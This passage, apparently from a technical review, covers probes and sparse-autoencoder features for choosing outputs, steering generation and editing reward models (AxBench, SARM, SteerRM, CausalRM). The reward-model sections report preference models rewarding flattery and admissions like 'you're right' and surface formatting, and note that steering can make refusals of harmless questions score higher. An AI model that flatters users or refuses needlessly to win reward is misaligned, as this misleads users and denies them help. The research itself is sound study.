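| P(true) | 67.3 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 47.2 |
| Minimum log-probability | 66.2 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 |
| Random candidate | 66.1 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 46.3 |
| Majority vote | 65.0 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 54.2 |
| Mean log-probability | 64.2 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 41.7 |
| Implicit process reward | 63.5 | 69.8 | 74.8 | 45.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 61.3 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 47.3 |

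Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The implicit process reward compares the probabilities a model assigns to a step before and after reinforcement learning, and P(true) is the model's own estimate of the probability that a candidate is correct. The random candidate is the most informative baseline because picking one of four independent samples at random is equivalent to drawing only one, so its 66.1% is the accuracy of ordinary sampling. Choosing with the probe raised accuracy by 6.2 points.

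The probe beat P(true) by 5 points on average, but it beat the best baseline for each model by only 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points. That baseline was different for each model, and choosing it from seven after the fact favors the baselines. Still, the comparison shows that most of the probe's clear advantage comes from one model. Some baseline results are also strange. On the smaller Qwen, a majority vote scored 12.5 points below a single random path, although voting normally helps on problems of this kind. This suggests either a lot of noise or different sampling settings.

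The data split adds to the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of MATH500 and do not say whether the search covered only the other 20%. If it did, the test had about 100 problems, and a single accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Repeating the run with new seeds does not remove the part of this error that comes from the choice of problems. If the search covered all 500, the probe was trained on most of them. The researchers also used the probe from the "optimal layer" without explaining how they chose that layer. Choosing the layer with the best search accuracy on the test problems would inflate the result.

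A transfer test partly addresses these doubts. Xu and colleagues took the probe trained on MATH500 with Llama and used it, without retraining, to guide a search on GSM8K. The guided search reached 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for a random candidate and 92.8% for the implicit process reward. None of the GSM8K problems came from the probe's training set, so memorised problems are unlikely to explain the result.

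None of the baselines is a separately trained verifier, such as a reward model trained on labelled reasoning steps. The dopamine probe was trained on many sampled continuations with checked answers, while the baselines used no such labels for scoring. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a trained probe can guide a search better than the model's own confidence, at least on average, but it leaves open whether the probe can replace an ordinary process reward model. The search also doesn't test whether a few neurons are enough, since the researchers describe using the full probe's prediction rather than the pruned version's.

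### Choosing single tokens

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, took the same idea down to individual tokens. They used 500 mathematical problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each problem, they picked a position where the model was very uncertain about the next token. Every token $t$ with a probability of at least 1% entered the candidate set $C(x)$ for that partial solution $x$. They sampled 128 continuations after each candidate, and the share that reached the right answer estimates its value $v(x,t)$. The target for their linear probes is the value relative to the pool:

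$$\Delta v(x,t) = v(x,t) - \frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{t' \in C(x)} v(x,t')$$

Subtracting the mean removes everything the candidates share, including the problem's difficulty, so a probe cannot do well just by detecting easy problems.

Ranking the candidates proved hard. The best probe ordered pairs of candidates with an AUC of 58.7%, compared with 50.9% for the model's own token probabilities. This figure covers only pairs whose estimated values differed by at least 8 points, which made up 13% of the untied pairs. It is also the highest result from several hundred combinations of layer, activation type and number of coordinates, so it is probably somewhat inflated. On average, the token the probe scored highest was worth 3.2 points less than the best candidate, while a randomly chosen token was worth 3.6 points less.

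Even such a weak signal may add up over many choices. Yang and colleagues fitted a probe on 400 of the problems and used it to choose up to 64 tokens per solution on the other 100. Continuations from the resulting partial solutions were correct 54.5% of the time, compared with 50.2% for standard sampling, a difference of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). However, choosing uniformly at random from the same candidate sets gave 51.8%, so some of the gain may come from trying less probable tokens. The probe beat this control by 2.7 points, but the intervals around both results are wide, so that lead may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues present the experiment as a test of the signal, not as a practical decoding method.

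### Prediction without causation, and the limits of the pool

Selection never changes the feature, so the feature does not need to cause quality. It only has to be higher, on average, in the better candidates of the same pool. SWIFT is a likely example. Guo and colleagues found that it gave unusually high or low weighted rewards to mathematical symbols, to words such as "answer" and "boxed", and to the marker that ends the model's reply. They take this to mean that it identifies key parts of the reasoning. It could equally be tracking whether the solution is complete, the confound that Nagilla and colleagues exposed in their SAE features. That would still help in choosing among candidates, since a solution is wrong if it breaks off before the answer. But pushing the activations towards "complete" might only make the model write a boxed answer sooner.

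The correlation has to hold among the candidates being ranked. A readout fitted to one model's outputs may rank another model's badly, and Guo and colleagues train a separate SWIFT for each generating model. A larger pool also contains more candidates with unusually high scores, some of them wrongly high. In their tests, accuracy fell as $n$ grew for several of the ready-made reward models.

Even a perfect score can select only from what the model produces. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes output $y$ in one attempt. Best-of-n can return $y$ only if it is among the $n$ samples, so

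$$P(\text{return } y) \le 1 - (1-\pi(y))^n \le n\,\pi(y)$$

The same bound applies to any set of acceptable outputs. If one output in 100 is acceptable, a pool of 256 contains at least one 92% of the time. If only one in 10,000 is acceptable, the chance falls to 2.5%. In step-by-step search, each choice among $K$ candidates can multiply a candidate's probability by up to $K$, so ten choices among four can multiply the probability of a whole solution by up to about a million. The search can therefore find solutions that best-of-4 would almost never find, but it can also raise the probability of bad solutions by as much if the score wrongly favors them.

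Prasad and colleagues encountered both limits with their trained model. Even with 32 samples per claim, 42% of the hallucinations the monitor caught were not successfully repaired, and selection did not help with those the monitor missed.

Choosing among $n$ outputs takes roughly $n$ times the computation of generating one, even when scoring adds almost nothing. Generating the samples in parallel saves time but not computation. Wu describes a variant that scores outputs while the model is still generating them and abandons the unpromising ones early. When the choice is made token by token, scoring also requires a lot of computation, because a reward model that reads text must run once for every candidate at every position. Some newer reward models avoid this by scoring all candidate tokens in a single pass. The probe of Yang and colleagues cannot do this, because it reads the activation at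 the candidate's own position, so the model must process each candidate before the probe can score it.

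## Strengthening a feature inside the generating model

Editing the activations during generation can produce text that the model would not write by itself. Unlike selection, though, it only helps if the later layers respond to the feature in the way the user wants.

### Three ways to edit an activation

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d$ to the activation at every token:

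$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

This assumes that $d$ has the same effect in every context and that every token needs the same shift. It shifts a token's activation by the same amount whether the feature is already strong or absent.

Clamping sets the feature to a target value $\tau$ instead. If $a$ is its current activity, then

$$x' = x + (\tau - a)\,d$$

Clamping applies a large push where the feature is weak and a negative one where the feature exceeds the target. It assumes that the SAE measures $a$ correctly and that one target suits every token. The second assumption is doubtful because most features are inactive on most tokens, so holding one at a high value throughout creates activations the model rarely produces on its own.

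Implementations also differ in how they handle the SAE's reconstruction error. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, run the activation through the SAE, change one entry, decode the result and add back the error $x - \hat{x}$. This gives exactly the formula above. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, don't add the error back, so their edit also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

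The third edit moves the activation in the direction in which a feature score $s$ rises fastest:

$$x' = x + \eta \nabla s(x)$$

For a linear probe, $s = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$ and $\nabla s = s(1-s)\,\theta$, so a gradient step again adds a multiple of $\theta$. The step shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 1. Its direction depends on the context only if the score has a more complicated form. Repeated steps move the activations away from those used to fit the score, so the gradient edit assumes that the score stays accurate there.

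Dathathri and colleagues edited GPT-2 in this way, using a classifier as the score. RE-Control (Kong et al., 2024) replaced the classifier with a value network that predicts the finished answer's reward from the model's hidden state. At each token, RE-Control moves the hidden state up the gradient of that prediction.

A recent version, by Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, applies the gradient to SAE features. The SAEs decompose queries, the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head draws information from. For each attribute $k$, such as "short route" or "safe route" in a grid with walls, the researchers average the feature activities $z$ over labelled examples to get a prototype $c_k$. The probability of the target attribute $T$ depends on how close $z$ is to each prototype:

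$$P_T = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - c_T \rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert z - c_k \rVert^2)}$$

The model first writes an ordinary draft. The method encodes the queries over the prompt and the draft, moves $z$ up the gradient of $\log P_T$ until the gradient nearly vanishes, then decodes the result and continues the generation. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P_k c_k\Big)$$

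so the push points from a weighted average of the prototypes towards the target. With only two attributes, it always lies along the line between their prototypes. The method then amounts to a fixed steering vector whose strength fades as $P_T$ approaches 1. With three attributes, as in the grid task (short, safe and long), the direction can vary too. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also tried moving $z$ straight to the target prototype, but this made the outputs less diverse.

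Clamping is easy to follow with small vectors. Take an activation $x = (1, 2)$ and a feature with decoder direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose its encoder has weights $e = (0.5, 1)$ and bias $-0.5$, so its activity is $a = 0.5 + 2 - 0.5 = 2$. Setting it to $\tau = 5$ means adding $3d$:

$$x' = (1, 2) + 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4)$$

The encoder now gives $1.4 + 4.4 - 0.5 = 5.3$, which overshoots the target because $e \cdot d$ is 1.1 rather than 1. The edit also unintentionally raises another feature, measured along $(1, 0)$, from 1 to 2.8. But suppose an output word's score depends on the position along $u = (0.8, -0.6)$. Since $u$ is perpendicular to $d$, the edit leaves this position at $-0.4$, and the word becomes no more likely.

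### Features that respond and features that act

As the example illustrates, an SAE feature's encoder determines which text activates it, while its decoder direction determines what an edit adds to the model's activations. People usually choose a feature by reading the passages that activate it, but they learn little from those passages about how the feature affects the output.

Arad and colleagues measure both properties. They first find the 20 tokens that the decoder direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output, without the layers in between. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked token from the list. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of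 $|V|$ tokens, then

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect on its topic, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount makes the model mention hair in an otherwise normal sentence. In the sampled features, input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while the middle layers scored low on both.

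Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of concept words in the steered text. But this test is close to circular, because it counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. The score also favours features that promote particular words. A feature for factual support might change many sentences when amplified without making any one word much more likely, so the filter would probably discard it.

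In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak link between features and behaviour partly to the fact that SAEs are usually trained on activations from a single layer. For each token, they use the product $\nabla J \cdot h_l$ to estimate how much each layer's activation $h_l$ contributes to the log-probability $J$ of the next token. They then train one SAE on the activations from the highest-scoring layers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the original activations with this SAE's reconstructions lowered the next-token loss by 0.20, whereas using those of a comparable single-layer SAE raised it by 0.10. But the choice of layer depends on the next token, which could account for part of the gain. During generation that token is unknown, so the user would have to specify a target.

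### The AxBench dispute

Whether SAE features are any good for steering became a matter of dispute in 2025, when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with simpler methods. In this benchmark, the steered model must follow an ordinary instruction and also work a given concept into its answer. Another language model rates the concept ($c$), the instruction-following ($i$) and the fluency ($f$) from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

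$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't score well just by filling the text with the concept. Averaged over two Gemma-2 models and two layers of each, SAE features scored 0.165. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additional weight matrices, scored 0.615. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used many features with no useful effect on the output. They repeated the SAE test on the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, with and without filtering the features by output score.

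| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered features with the figure from AxBench. The unfiltered features already scored higher than that figure, so other differences in the set-up must also matter. The filter accounts for about 70% of the improvement at layer 20, but only 25% at layer 31. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts.

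In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen attributed the problem to the labels. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue where language models wrote most of the feature descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall, adjusted for how common the tag was. They discarded rare tags, as well as features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum.

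With these labels, features from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, scoring around 0.6 compared with the original 0.14 to 0.19. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their results by forum and do not report an overall average. They tuned the procedure on layer 32 with seven of the forums, but it also worked on layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. The output score made only a modest difference. This is surprising given Arad's results, and suggests that accurate labels already favour features that affect the output.

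The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the baseline from AxBench and did not retrain it on their own concepts. Their concepts are simple topics, which are easier to work into a text, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the old labels. They had another advantage in choosing a separate strength for each feature, since AxBench used one strength for all features. The ratings for the concept alone are better evidence that the labels mattered. On those ratings, the features nearly matched prompting with the new labels but were clearly behind it with Neuronpedia's labels.

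AxBench therefore seems to have underestimated the best SAE features, but it gives a fair idea of what happens when someone picks a feature by its published description. The later results also come from one family of models. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs, and they acknowledge that prompting is still better overall for Gemma.

### Choosing a feature at every token

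All of these tests amplify one feature throughout the text. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network, the policy, to choose a new feature at every token. The problem has the standard parts of reinforcement learning:

- The state is the activation $x_t$ at one layer of Gemma-2-2B.
- The action is the choice of one SAE feature $i$, after which the program replaces the activation with $x_t + c\,d_i$. The strength $c$ is fixed in advance.
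- The reward $r$ depends on the finished output. For a multiple-choice question it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and for the safety tasks it depends on whether the model refuses.

A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward $V(x_t)$. Training makes a choice more likely if the actual reward $r$ is higher than this estimate. To stop the policy from always using the same few features, the method permits only a small set of features at the start of each output and adds others once they have become active on their own.

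The table shows scores in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 41.46 | 49.12 | +7.66 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (avoiding stereotypes) | 60.17 | 65.86 | +5.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.06 | 55.37 | +3.31 |
| XSTest (answering harmless requests that sound harmful) | 86.35 | 87.62 | +1.27 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 54.62 | 55.65 | +1.03 |

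On three other benchmarks, the gain was below half a point. The controls also make the larger gains less impressive. On MMLU, the unedited model sometimes fails to give one of the four permitted letters. Forcing it to choose a letter raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and the policy then reached 55.55%, so better answers account for only 0.36 points of the gain. On HarmBench, always amplifying the most active feature gave 48.03%, almost as much as the trained policy, and the unedited model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 9 points. The best evidence that the policy learned useful choices comes from the ambiguous BBQ questions, where amplifying the most active feature or a random one did not help.

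The method also logs which feature it amplified at each token, and Cho and colleagues regard this log as the method's main use. The log records the edits accurately, but a feature's name does not always explain why amplifying it worked. Amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped the model solve speed calculations, while amplifying one for mathematical notation failed on some arithmetic.

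### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

One way to try to improve a model's reasoning is to amplify features that are active while it reconsiders its work. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten words that express hesitation, reflection or a change of approach, and ranked the 65,536 features of an SAE by how much of each feature's activity fell near these words. They then picked 46 of the top 200 by hand. For each one, they added its decoder direction to the model's activations, scaled to twice the feature's highest recorded activity.

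In a first test on MATH500, strengthening nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four points. Galichin and colleagues then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened the reasoning, on three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent after a majority vote over four answers, followed by the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

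| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | GPQA Diamond accuracy | AIME 2024 length | MATH500 length | GPQA Diamond length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

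These results do not support longer reasoning as the general explanation for higher accuracy, although the paper's summary links the two. Strengthening feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME and also improved the other two scores, with slightly shorter reasoning on all three benchmarks. Strengthening feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning most but improved accuracy little. Extra length may still have helped in other cases, such as feature 16441. One could test this by having the unedited model reason for the same number of tokens, for instance by making it continue whenever it would otherwise stop.

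It is also uncertain how much of the improvement is real. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is from 16 correct answers to 20. The researchers had used MATH500 to select the features, which inflates the gains on that benchmark. A push of the same size in a random direction would be a useful control, because any disturbance might sometimes get the model out of an unproductive line of thought.

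### Strength and side effects

A feature must be strengthened enough to change the output, but not so much that it ruins the text. At high strength, the "hair" feature in Arad and colleagues' work makes the model repeat only the word "hair". In a 2024 Anthropic case study evaluating feature steering on social biases, Durmus and colleagues introduced the term "sweet spot" for the range where steering changes the output without noticeably damaging the model's other abilities. They also found that amplifying a feature related to one kind of bias could change the model's answers about another.

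No single range of strengths works in every case. Galichin and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 times a feature's highest recorded activity and settled on 1 to 3 times. Jørgensen and Hansen tried target values from 100 to 575 and chose one for each feature. The suitable strength also depends on the layer. Activation vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, so adding the same amount changes an early layer's activations proportionally more. Cho and colleagues found that large values worked badly in early layers.

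Even fluent text can ignore the user's request. In AxBench, stronger steering lowered the ratings for instruction-following. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model with an amplified "China" feature answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer the highest rating for the concept and zero for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

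Some side effects follow from the geometry, because adding $\alpha d$ shifts the reading along any other direction $v$ by $\alpha\, v \cdot d$. If two features are almost perpendicular, with $v \cdot d = 0.02$, then $\alpha = 10$ shifts the other reading by only 0.2, but $\alpha = 300$ shifts it by 6. In a large SAE, many thousands of features shift in this way. Later layers can amplify or dampen these shifts, so the final effect on behaviour is hard to predict from the size of $\alpha$.

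Detecting side effects requires measuring performance on tasks other than the target. Cho and colleagues trained a separate policy for each benchmark, so their gain in refusing harmful requests doesn't show how that policy affects arithmetic. A feature can affect even related tasks differently. Feature 3942 raised the AIME score by 3.4 points, equivalent to one problem, but lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 3.5.

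The effect of an edit can also depend on where it is made. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared edits to the queries with edits to the main stream of activations that runs through all layers. At a fixed strength, editing the main stream changed activations in later layers 10 to 100 times as much as editing the queries did. Stronger edits to the main stream also shifted next-token probabilities further, with diminishing returns in task success. Query edits achieved comparable control with a much smaller shift in those probabilities.

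## Strengthening a feature inside a reward model

Editing a reward model changes only the scores it gives to drafts, so it cannot garble a draft the way strong steering can. Users see a difference only once someone uses the new scores to choose drafts or train the generating model. It helps to know which features the scores depend on before editing the model.

### What moved one preference model's scores

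The 2024 study that removed an "I don't know" feature from a preference model with 7 billion parameters also examined many other features. It used an SAE with about 32,000 features for each of six layers. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too much computation, so the researcher estimated the effects from gradients, then removed the 300 features with the largest estimates one at a time and measured the change in reward.

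Many of the influential features were superficial. Features for repeated text and for parts of web addresses lowered the reward, and answers with made-up addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. Features for "Thank you", "No problem", "You're right" and "I stand corrected" raised the reward. When the researcher added "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France, its score rose. On several factual questions, answers written to tell the user "you're right" and admit a mistake also scored much higher. Removing the responsible features lowered the inflated scores, but often not to the level of the plain answer, so other features must have contributed.

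These results may exaggerate how crude the model is. Its training data contained few, if any, replies like "Thank you. No problem!", so the test partly shows how it handles unfamiliar text. Other influential features tracked useful qualities, such as staying on topic. The study also had no comparison with the simpler method of reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common and editing an answer to test the guess.

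### What changing one weight does

An ordinary reward model computes its score from the last activation $x$ with a linear readout, $r = u \cdot x$. If an SAE approximates $x$ by $c + \sum_i f_i d_i$, the score becomes

$$r \approx u \cdot c + \sum_i (u \cdot d_i)\, f_i$$

so each feature has a fixed weight, $u \cdot d_i$. A feature at an earlier layer has no fixed weight, because the later layers transform its contribution in a way that depends on the text. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the readout directly to the features, which makes their weighted sum $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$ exact. The difference between the rewards of two answers A and B is then

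$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^A - z_i^B)$$

Raising the weight $w_k$ by $\delta$ changes this difference by $\delta\,(z_k^A - z_k^B)$, so a feature that is equally active in both answers can't change their order, however large its weight.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. The table gives invented feature activities for three answers.

| | Weight | A: gives instructions | B: declines, suggests asking the neighbour | C: declines in one sentence |
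|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful advice | −0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **1.4** | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| **Reward with the ethics weight at 0.4** | | 1.4 | **1.7** | 1.2 |

Answer A has the highest reward at first, but B's is higher once the weight on ethical considerations passes 0.3. The rewards for B and C stay 0.5 apart because the feature is equally active in both. The change also applies to every other prompt. If a needless refusal of a harmless question activates the feature at 3, the refusal's reward also rises by 0.6.

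### SARM: a reward model built from sparse features

To build their model, SARM, Zhang and colleagues first trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the activation at the last token of each sentence, which they expected to reflect the whole sentence rather than a single word. The SAE has 16 features for each dimension of the activation and sets all but the most active ones to zero. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of the 65,536 features stay active.

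They then discarded the layers above the SAE and gave each feature a weight. They trained these weights and the layers below the SAE on about 80,000 human preferences with the usual reward-model loss, keeping the SAE's encoder fixed. SARM computes its reward from the features active at the last token of the answer.

Even with a fixed encoder, a feature's meaning can change, because the layers below the encoder can learn to activate the feature on new kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the features after this training, so the names at least refer to the finished model. But some of the names are too generous for the texts that activate the features. The feature named "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of the texts that activate it is an offer to answer further questions. The "calculations and programming" feature is active on boxed final answers. The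 offer and the boxed answers could both be surface cues like "No problem". The product $w_i z_i$ gives each feature's exact contribution to the score, though *reward-lens* (2026) reports that in ordinary reward models, the contributions of components are a poor guide to their causal importance.

The researchers tested SARM on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models pick the better answer. The table gives scores in per cent. "Ties" covers questions with several equally good answers.

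| | SARM-4B | Skywork-Llama-8B | GPT-4.1 | SARM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 4.3 | 7.5 | not given | 2.7 |
| Overall | 73.6 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 58.6 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 34.4 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 94.1 | 73.4 | 86.3 |
| Ties | 79.6 | 71.7 | 85.4 | 55.6 |

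SARM-4B has the highest overall score in the comparison. The most informative comparison is with Skywork, which comes from the same project as SARM's training data. About 1.3 points of SARM-4B's 1.8-point lead over Skywork come from the ties category, and SARM-4B is slightly worse on factuality and safety. The two smaller SARM models scored below every open model in the comparison, so only the largest supports the claim that interpretability does not reduce performance. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, and training that layer on the preference data, lowered the overall score to 68.4, which suggests that the SAE features are useful. An ordinary readout on the same half of the Llama model would be a more direct control, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

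The researchers also tried changing SARM's preferences by strengthening a safety feature. They chose the feature with a score from *SAFER* (2025), a study that looked for safety features in a reward model and tested them by corrupting or cleaning preference data. The score is higher for features that are more active on the preferred answers to safety prompts than on the rejected ones. The researchers multiplied the weight of the top-scoring feature by a constant and recomputed the rewards on RewardBench 2. Rewards clearly rose for preferred answers to safety prompts and stayed largely unchanged for everything else, including rejected answers to safety prompts.

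Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the feature causally controls the reward, but the formula guarantees that a larger positive weight raises the reward wherever the feature is active. The experiment tested where the feature is active, and that result is encouraging. But a change in preference depends on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the researchers show only the overall score distributions. They also pooled the rejected safety answers with all the non-safety data, where a shift in a small group would be hard to see. The accuracy on safety prompts before and after the change would have been more informative.

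### SteerRM: suppressing features for format

Many reward models prefer an answer with headings and bold text to a plain one, even when the plain one is correct. *SteerRM* describes how to weaken this preference without retraining. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, a simple formatting language, along with plain versions that kept the same words. They ran both versions through the reward model and used existing SAEs, trained on the underlying Llama model, to read the features. For each feature $j$, they computed how much more active it was on the Markdown version, then took the mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$ of this difference over all pairs. After rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, they ranked the features by

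$$\text{score}_j = \frac{m_j}{v_j + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This favours features that respond to formatting strongly and consistently. The search covered the first ten layers, where the SAEs still reconstructed the reward model's activations well, and most of the best candidates were in layers 1 to 3. One feature was active on the double asterisks that mark bold text, although its published description says that it responds to passages highlighting key attributes.

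While the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets the ten top-ranked features to zero and replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The researchers tested this on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one in easy comparisons, the same formatting in normal ones and worse formatting in hard ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over six reward models.

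| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Subtracting the average Markdown direction | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

The loss on easy comparisons is partly intended, since good formatting had helped the models pick the right answer there. If formatting no longer mattered, the easy and hard scores should be about equal. SteerRM narrowed the gap between them from 41.9 to 29.5 points, or by roughly 30%. Other differences in style, such as length, may account for some of the remaining gap.

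The researchers conclude from the last row of the table that decomposing activations into sparse features is essential. But their alternative subtracts the same vector $d$ from the activations of every answer, and in a linear readout such a subtraction cancels:

$$u \cdot (x_A - d) - u \cdot (x_B - d) = u \cdot (x_A - x_B)$$

It can change a ranking only through its side effects in the nonlinear layers. Zeroing a feature removes however much of it each answer contains. Removing each activation's own component along the Markdown direction would make the comparison fairer. Reconstructing the activations without zeroing any features would be another useful control, because reconstruction at a single layer already changed rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 on average.

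The method also worked on a reward model based on Gemma, raising its hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%. In a separate test, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to incorrect answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it back to 66.0%. The test had 200 items, so this recovery is ten answers.

Reusing one reward model's selected features in another was riskier. In Tulu, a reward model with the same Llama architecture, strengthening these features raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and lowered the overall score by 6.5 points. The same feature can evidently matter much more to one reward model than to another.

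### Separating relevant and irrelevant factors by training

SteerRM requires someone to name the bias in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training a new reward model, CausalRM, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). CausalRM splits its final activation into two vectors and computes the reward from only the "causal" one. A small network is trained to predict human preferences from the other vector, and training adjusts the split to make that prediction fail. Training also requires the two vectors together to preserve the original activation, while a penalty limits the information in each.

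This training does not by itself separate causes from correlates. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, length predicts their preferences, so the training pushes information about length out of the "non-causal" vector and may push it into the vector that determines the reward. Only the penalty on the reward vector counteracts this. The evidence for CausalRM therefore has to come from tests. In one test, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers. When they added the phrase at random to test answers, CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than a version trained on clean data. For a standard reward model, the gap was 11.4 points. Unlike SAE features, the two vectors have no named parts, so users cannot adjust one preference on its own.

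### From the reward to the text

A changed reward can affect the output immediately through best-of-n or a search over partial solutions. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, edit a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, during a beam search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. In one of their examples, the original model gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They labelled steps as normal or as wrong but highly scored, and used statistical tests to find SAE features that differed between the groups. For each new step $x$, they calculate the reward at different values $z$ of a suspect feature and average the results:

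$$\tilde r(x) = \sum_z P(z)\, r(x, z)$$

Here $P(z)$ is how often each value occurs in the training data. If the feature only adds $wz$ to the reward, this average adds the same constant to every step, so it ranks the steps as deleting the feature would. Averaging and deletion differ only when the feature's effect depends on the rest of the text. Song and colleagues report that the adjustment improved final-answer accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, while changing random features had little effect.

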